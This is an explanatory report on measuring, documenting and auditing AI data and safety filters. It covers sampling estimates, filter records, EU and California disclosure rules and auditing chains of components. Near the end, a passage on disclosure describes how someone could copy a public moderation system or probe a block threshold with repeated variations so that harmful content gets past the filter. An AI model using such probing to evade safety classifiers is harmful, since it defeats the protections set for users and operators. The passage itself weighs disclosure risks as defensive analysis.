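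Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of selection depends on its views and a risk score, with a small minimum so that no item has a chance of zero. For three kinds of violation, the sample contained 6 to 11 times the share of violating items that sampling by views alone produced. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the interval around the estimate by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring violations with very large weights dominated the estimate.

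Other recent results also favour weighted sampling, with exceptions. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) drew equal numbers of items from each of ten score bands and cut the spread of its recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined bands with score-based sampling to estimate a classifier's overall error rate. On a dataset where only 0.44% of decisions were wrong, 500 labels chosen this way were about as useful as 3,000 random ones. On a small cancer dataset, where the scores predicted errors poorly, score-based sampling without the bands did slightly worse than random sampling.

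Leaving out the weights can distort precision as well as recall. For their main precision figure, Singh and colleagues sampled about 111 posts from each of nine Bluesky labels and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. But about 70% of all labels in those nine categories were for pornography, where they agreed every time, and only 2% were for rudeness, where they agreed half the time. Weighting each category by its number of labels gives a precision of about 95%. Only the weighted figure estimates how often a typical label is right, but the unweighted one is also useful because it keeps the many correct pornography labels from masking the errors on rudeness.

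More labels don't fix mistakes by the reviewers themselves. Harmful items are so rare among passed requests that a tiny false-positive rate matters. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, then about one of the two harmful requests in the original sample is probably a mistake. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction,

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where f is the reviewers' false-positive rate and r is their recall. With f = 0.1% and r = 90%, the measured rate of 0.2% falls to 0.11%, and the estimate of missed requests drops from 1,960 to about 1,090. Pinterest's reviewers are mostly language models, and the company has people check a random subsample of their labels to estimate f and r.

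### How particle physicists do it

Physicists have long used filters that permanently discard data. The ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, can't record every collision, so it uses filters called triggers to select which to keep. To measure these triggers, it saves a sample that includes some collisions picked at random and a larger number of the energetic collisions that interest physicists most.

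According to slides from CERN, the sample has about a million collisions, each weighted to correct for the rate at which the system sampled it. To predict how often a new trigger would fire, physicists run it on the sample, add up the weights of the collisions it keeps, and divide by the time the sample covers. *Configuration, Performance, and Commissioning of the ATLAS b-jet Triggers* (2025) describes using such data to estimate the rates of proposed triggers before the detector started a new run. An AI developer with a weighted bypass sample could test a new threshold in the same way.

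ATLAS also uses one trigger to measure another. *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* (2011) calculated what share of the collisions kept by one trigger had also fired a second, independent trigger. To measure a safety filter this way, one would collect harmful requests with a different classifier and count how many the filter blocks. This avoids searching through thousands of harmless requests, but two safety classifiers are rarely independent. Both tend to catch the obvious cases, so the filter's recall would look too high. Agarwal and colleagues reject a related method for content moderation on similar grounds, because the most obviously wrong removals are the most likely both to fail an audit and to attract an appeal.

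### Checking safety filters without answering

For some filters, collecting a bypass sample means actually letting items through. The payments company Stripe blocks transactions that look fraudulent, and it can't find out whether a payment would have been fraudulent without allowing it. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains how adding some randomness to these decisions lets a company evaluate its current model and collect unbiased training data for the next one, though it also lets through some extra fraud.

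Measuring a safety filter seldom requires this, because reviewers can label a random sample of blocked requests while users still get a refusal or a fallback. Pinterest similarly separates measurement from enforcement, and never removes content because of the labels from its sample. To learn what the main model would have done with a blocked request, the developer can run it in a closed test environment without sending the answer to anyone.

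Outsiders can sometimes rescore items too. Singh and colleagues copied Bluesky's automated moderation system, using the site's published rules and the commercial image classifier behind them, and ran Bluesky posts through it. Their copy flagged 93% of the posts that Bluesky's system had labelled, close enough for them to study the system's mistakes without using the live system.

Offline reviewers see only the text of a request, so they have to guess the sender's purpose in ambiguous cases such as "find vulnerabilities in my code". Sampled conversations can also contain private information, which limits who should read them and how long the developer should keep them.

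### Training with and without the filter

All of these methods describe the data. To find out how a filter affects the main model, a developer has to train one version on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, keeping everything else the same, as OpenAI did with GLIDE. A third version, trained on a random sample of the unfiltered data equal in size to the filtered set, is also useful. Comparing it with the filtered version separates the effect of what the filter removed from the effect of having less data.

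Chance can easily produce a difference as large as a filter's effect. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,050 models that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained on 25 datasets, several of which differed mainly in their quality filter. They trained models with 1 billion parameters three times on each dataset, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. For some datasets, scores across these runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. At that level of noise, one run with a filter and one without could differ by 5 points even if the filter had no effect, and a 3-point difference between the averages of three runs each would still be unconvincing. An average over many tests is less noisy, but a gap of a point or two on one benchmark, from one run of each model, is weak evidence about a filter.

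Training a large model several times is too expensive for most developers, so they experiment on small ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets for a model with 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on exam-style tests such as ARC were much easier to predict than results on HellaSwag. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) likewise found that the choice of data usually affects small and large models similarly, even when one uses 175 times as much computation as the other, but that the effects can differ if the small model is too small. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), dataset rankings from small models trained in the usual way agreed only modestly with those from large models, and making smaller adjustments at each training step improved the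 agreement.

A test on a small model can also rank two filters correctly but give a wrong estimate of how much they reduce a large model's abilities. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the effect of filtering out medical text grew with model size, so testing only their smallest models would have understated it.

The choice of test text matters just as much. Mansour and Heckel trained one small model on C4 and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured perplexity, where lower is better. On new text from C4, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 43.5 and the C4 model 30.5. On Wikipedia articles, the FineWeb-Edu model was slightly better, at 45.4 against 47.3. The two datasets differ in more than their filters, but a developer who tested only on polished writing could easily miss a loss like the one on C4. Testing on a random sample of the removed data, divided by group and kept out of training, would reveal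 such losses more directly. The developer would still have to decide which losses matter, since some, such as worse prediction of advertisements, may not matter to anyone.

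## How to document and audit filters

Once a developer has measured a filter, the results need to go somewhere, or the next person to use the data will have to guess what the filter removed. A *filter record* is a short document that describes one filter, and its owner updates it whenever the filter changes. Here is a record for an invented classifier that screens questions to an online pharmacy's chatbot:

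| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the chatbot from helping people misuse prescription drugs |
| Version | 3.2, a small fine-tuned language model |
| Training labels | Two pharmacists labelled each of 8,000 English questions; a translation model put 1,500 of them into Spanish, with the labels unchanged |
| Threshold | Blocks at a score of 0.80 or more |
| Pass rate, October 2026 | 97.7% of 400,000 questions (98.0% of 340,000 in English, 96.0% of 60,000 in Spanish) |
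| Harmless questions blocked | About 0.9% (0.6% in English, 2.4% in Spanish) |
| Precision | 62% |
| Recall | 88% (95% interval roughly 80% to 93%) |
| Source of the error figures | Reviewers labelled 300 blocked questions in each language and 5,000 random passed ones |
| Fate of blocked questions | The user gets a notice and a link to a pharmacist; the company keeps the text for 30 days and doesn't train on it |
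| Owner | Head of the chatbot safety team |
| Last change | 1 October 2026: threshold lowered from 0.85 to 0.80 |

According to the pass rates, the classifier blocks Spanish questions twice as often as English ones. Among questions the reviewers labelled harmless, it blocks Spanish ones four times as often. One possible reason, based on the entry on training labels, is that translated English may not resemble what Spanish-speaking customers type. The company could test this by labelling some real Spanish questions and retraining the classifier on them.

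A threshold means little without the filter's version number, because retraining can change every score. Anyone who studies the chatbot's logs also needs the date of the last change. If questions about painkillers fell in October, a stricter threshold might be the reason. Filters change often. Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in the model's first three months.

Other filters need similar entries. For a quality classifier, the record can describe the reference set instead of the training labels, and it should include pass rates by topic and language. A retriever usually has no threshold, so its record would list k, the embedding model, the date of the index, recall at k, and the documents it almost never retrieves.

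### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers already have several forms for this kind of information. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets*, lists of questions for a dataset's creators to answer, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The questions include whether the creators removed any items and whether they saved the raw data, which is needed to count the filter's errors later. But the answers are free text, so creators can write "we removed low-quality pages" without giving pass rates.

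Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* a year later. A model card gives a model's intended use, its performance for different groups and, where relevant, its decision threshold. The format would suit filters well, since most filters are models. But developers mostly write cards for the main model, and often write none. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a large study that found cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

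A *system card* describes a product and its safeguards, so it is the natural place to document a safety classifier. System cards have no standard format. Anthropic has published several of the entries such a record needs for Fable 5's classifiers, including their purpose, what happens to flagged requests and some error rates. These details are spread across a system card, a launch announcement, help pages and later posts, and the rates have different denominators. OpenAI's documentation explains what happens to a flagged request in Codex but doesn't state how often the checks flag requests.

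The Olmo 3 report gives more numbers, including the threshold for the English classifier, the number of documents each rule removed, and the topic classifier's precision and recall. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models and data openly, so it has less reason than a company to keep these details private.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of each model's training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the section on removing illegal content, providers must give a general description of measures such as keyword lists and classifiers. The section excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A provider therefore has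 to mention a filter for terrorist material but can leave a quality classifier out of that section, even one that removed 90% of the text.

Quality filters can still appear elsewhere in the summary, because a provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to selecting that part. But a dataset counts as large only if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type used in training. Suppose a provider trains on 8 trillion tokens of public text, including 200 billion that a classifier picked from a collection of 5 trillion. Those 200 billion tokens are only 2.5% of the total, so the provider doesn't have to name the collection or explain the selection.

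The figures for overall size are just as coarse. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A provider that cut 9 trillion tokens down to 90 billion would tick the same box as one that kept them all. Providers that crawl the web themselves must also list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small firms. This could help an outsider see whose pages passed the filters, but the requirement doesn't cover ready-made public collections such as Common Crawl, the source of many filtered datasets.

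The template also covers which AI models generated synthetic training data, but not which models helped to clean data, so Llama's indirect role in choosing SmolLM3's mathematical pages seems to be exempt. Blankvoort and colleagues gave SmolLM3's summary a B+ for transparency, so a provider can apparently get a good grade without explaining who or what selected its pages.

The mandatory sections don't cover retrieved documents unless the model learns from them. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that these documents may significantly influence a model's answers, and lets providers describe them voluntarily.

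The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form*, in which the provider gives a general description of how it processed its data, including filtering. The provider shares that description with companies that build on its model. It also explains how it selected data and describes any measures against unsuitable sources or bias, but it gives those answers only to regulators, and only when the EU's AI Office requests them. The form recommends 200 to 400 words for each of these answers and has no field for thresholds, pass rates or error rates.

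California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians and covers 12 topics. Developers must disclose "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of their datasets, and its purpose, according to the text archived by AGORA as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Earlier drafts were stronger and required "a description" of the cleaning, according to analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the final wording, a developer could probably satisfy this requirement by stating that it filtered its data to improve quality and remove harmful text.

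The table compares the three sets of requirements:

| | EU public summary | EU code's form | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | Regulators on request; companies building on the model get parts of it | Anyone |
| Filters for illegal content | General description | Description for regulators | Whether the developer processed the data, and why |
| Filters for quality | Only the general approach, and only for parts of large public datasets | General description | Whether the developer processed the data, and why |
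| Thresholds, pass rates and errors | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Both laws are in force, but neither has been tested much. The EU's duty to publish summaries began on August 2, 2025, for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a breach of the summary rule, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that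 build on others' models, so a company that suspects an undisclosed filter in a model it buys can now report it.

Before enforcement began, compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for public summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Phi-4's document got a D and an F. Its answer to a question about the use of public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft hadn't labelled the document as a public summary, so it may not have been trying to meet the standard.

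xAI has challenged California's AB 2013 in court. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a federal judge refused in March to block the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that refusal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

Public scorecards can cover more than the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, rates AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator in the first edition, in 2023, was whether a developer described any filter it used to remove harmful data. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. New indicators and newly added companies may account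 for part of the fall.

### Auditing the whole chain

Even a complete record for every filter might not explain what a product does, because filters affect one another. Neumann and Singh call these combined effects a *cascade* and argue that auditors should study the cascade itself. Most audits today examine either the language model alone, which misses filters that other companies add later, or the finished product from outside, which may reveal a bad answer but not the component that caused it.

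In one example, a company provides a mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and the system adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database. An outside firm's classifier labels all of this a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report about the employee, who may only have had a bad afternoon.

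Every component in this example may have worked as designed. The database returned real messages, and the classifier's output may have been reasonable given its input. If the outside firm tested its classifier only on single messages, it would miss the problem. An auditor with access to the whole chain could rerun the employee's message without the added history. If the classifier no longer flagged a crisis, the combination of retrieval and classification would be the likely cause.

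Neumann and Singh recommend research on tracking data as it passes between components and on testing different configurations. Their paper is an argument and includes no such audit, so it offers no evidence of how often cascades cause harm or what it would take to find them. As a modest first step, each filter's record could name the components immediately before and after it. Companies would also need to attach a shared identifier to each request so that an auditor could match logs across companies.

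Summaries passed along the chain cannot replace this access. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) studies what happens when each firm explains only its own model. Suppose a hiring tool uses one firm's software to read CVs and another's to rate candidates. To explain a rejection, the tool's developer has to combine its own explanation with those from its suppliers. Each explanation estimates, with some error, how the output would change if the inputs changed slightly.

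The researchers proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. For instance, if each additional firm multiplied the error by 1.5, four additional firms would multiply it by about five, not counting the new errors those firms introduced. In simulations with small neural networks, applicants who followed the combined explanation had to change more to reverse a decision than those who followed an explanation of the whole system.

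### How upstream fairness carries over

Hopkins and colleagues also examined whether a model inherits fairness from its base model. A company might assume that a base model trained to treat groups alike will still do so after fine-tuning, or that it can freely adjust the model if it wants different behavior.

They tested this with Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds. Most water birds appear against water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. The background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as a person's sex, and a fair classifier would identify the bird equally well against either. The researchers trained each base model to minimise

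prediction error + α × unfairness

where α sets how heavily the training penalises unfairness. They then fine-tuned the base models with a penalty of the same form. They varied α from 0 to 25.6 at both stages, used three definitions of unfairness, and trained over 10,000 models in total. One definition was the gap between the two backgrounds in how often the model gave a positive answer.

Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, so a company can't rely on inheriting it. But the stronger the base model's fairness penalty, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned models. The type of penalty used on the base model mattered more than the type used in fine-tuning.

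The paper's theory suggests why. In a simplified version, a base model turns an input x into features φᵢ(x) and adds them up with weights wᵢ. Fine-tuning keeps the features and replaces the weights with new ones, rᵢ:

base model = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x)

fine-tuned model = Σ rᵢφᵢ(x)

Let ε_p and ε_v measure how strongly the base and fine-tuned models' predictions depend on one sensitive attribute. Let η_v measure how strongly the fine-tuned model's predictions depend on a second attribute, which its developer wants to keep low. Then the overall size of the new weights, ‖r‖, has a lower and an upper limit:

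(ε_v / ε_p) · C₁ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ depend on other details of the models. Suppose the developer wants the fine-tuned model to use the first attribute ten times as strongly as the base model does. The left side then requires weights of at least 10 × C₁. The right side allows weights that large only if η_v is big enough, so undoing one upstream choice can make it harder to meet another goal.

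These experiments used small image classifiers and one dataset, and they varied the training penalty rather than the training data. A filter that removes most of a group's writing also affects which features a base model learns, so it might create a similar burden for companies that later fine-tune the model for that group, though nobody tested this here. The results do support auditing the finished model as well as its base, and telling downstream developers about fairness constraints used upstream.

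### What disclosure would give away

One main reason for companies to keep filter details private is that people who know exactly how a safety filter works may find it easier to get past. Singh and colleagues could copy Bluesky's moderation system partly because its rules are public. Someone who wanted to post harmful material could use such a copy to reword a post until it passed, without anyone noticing the attempts. Neumann and Singh accept that disclosure can help attackers and propose releasing sensitive details selectively.

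The other reason is competition. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only general summaries, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret the law would expose. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state's filing describes public access to this information as "an important governmental interest". The EU made a similar compromise in its template, which deliberately protects the details of how providers curate their data.

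Both objections are much stronger for some entries in a filter record than for others. Publishing the pharmacy classifier's training examples or model weights would help people evade it, but publishing its block rates (2.3% of all questions and 0.9% of harmless ones), its owner or the date of its last change would not.

Publishing figures broken down by group needs more care. If the pharmacy published a much lower recall for Spanish than for English, people seeking drugs to misuse would know which language to try. It could safely publish the share of harmless questions blocked in each language, which is what customers most need to know, and give recall by language only to auditors.

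A quality classifier's pass rates can be commercially sensitive even if the classifier itself stays private. Wettig and colleagues got most of the benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier by copying only the mix of topics and formats it selects. A rival could reconstruct that mix from pass rates by topic and format, because the original web data are public. Pass rates by language or region would reveal less about the mix while still showing whose writing the filter removes.

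Block notices also show senders that a request crossed the filter's threshold, so someone could send many variations to find where the threshold is. An ordinary refusal reveals the same thing, so a notice adds little unless the alternative is a hidden intervention. When Anthropic made one of Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible, it expected to flag more harmless requests, so openness can make a filter worse for ordinary users. A developer can limit probing by restricting accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

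Confidential access lets an auditor see information that shouldn't be public. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards under such an arrangement. The European Commission (2025) notes in the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice that recipients of a provider's documentation must respect trade secrets and protect the information with adequate cybersecurity. This answers most of the objection about rivals, provided the regulator keeps its systems secure. It helps customers less, because they have to trust that the regulator asked for the right numbers, which the current form doesn't include.

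An auditor also depends on the records the developer has kept. The pharmacy in the example deletes blocked questions after 30 days, so an audit that began in December could read October's error rates but couldn't recalculate them. Keeping a small random sample of these questions for longer, with names and other personal details removed, would let the auditor check the reviewers' labels.
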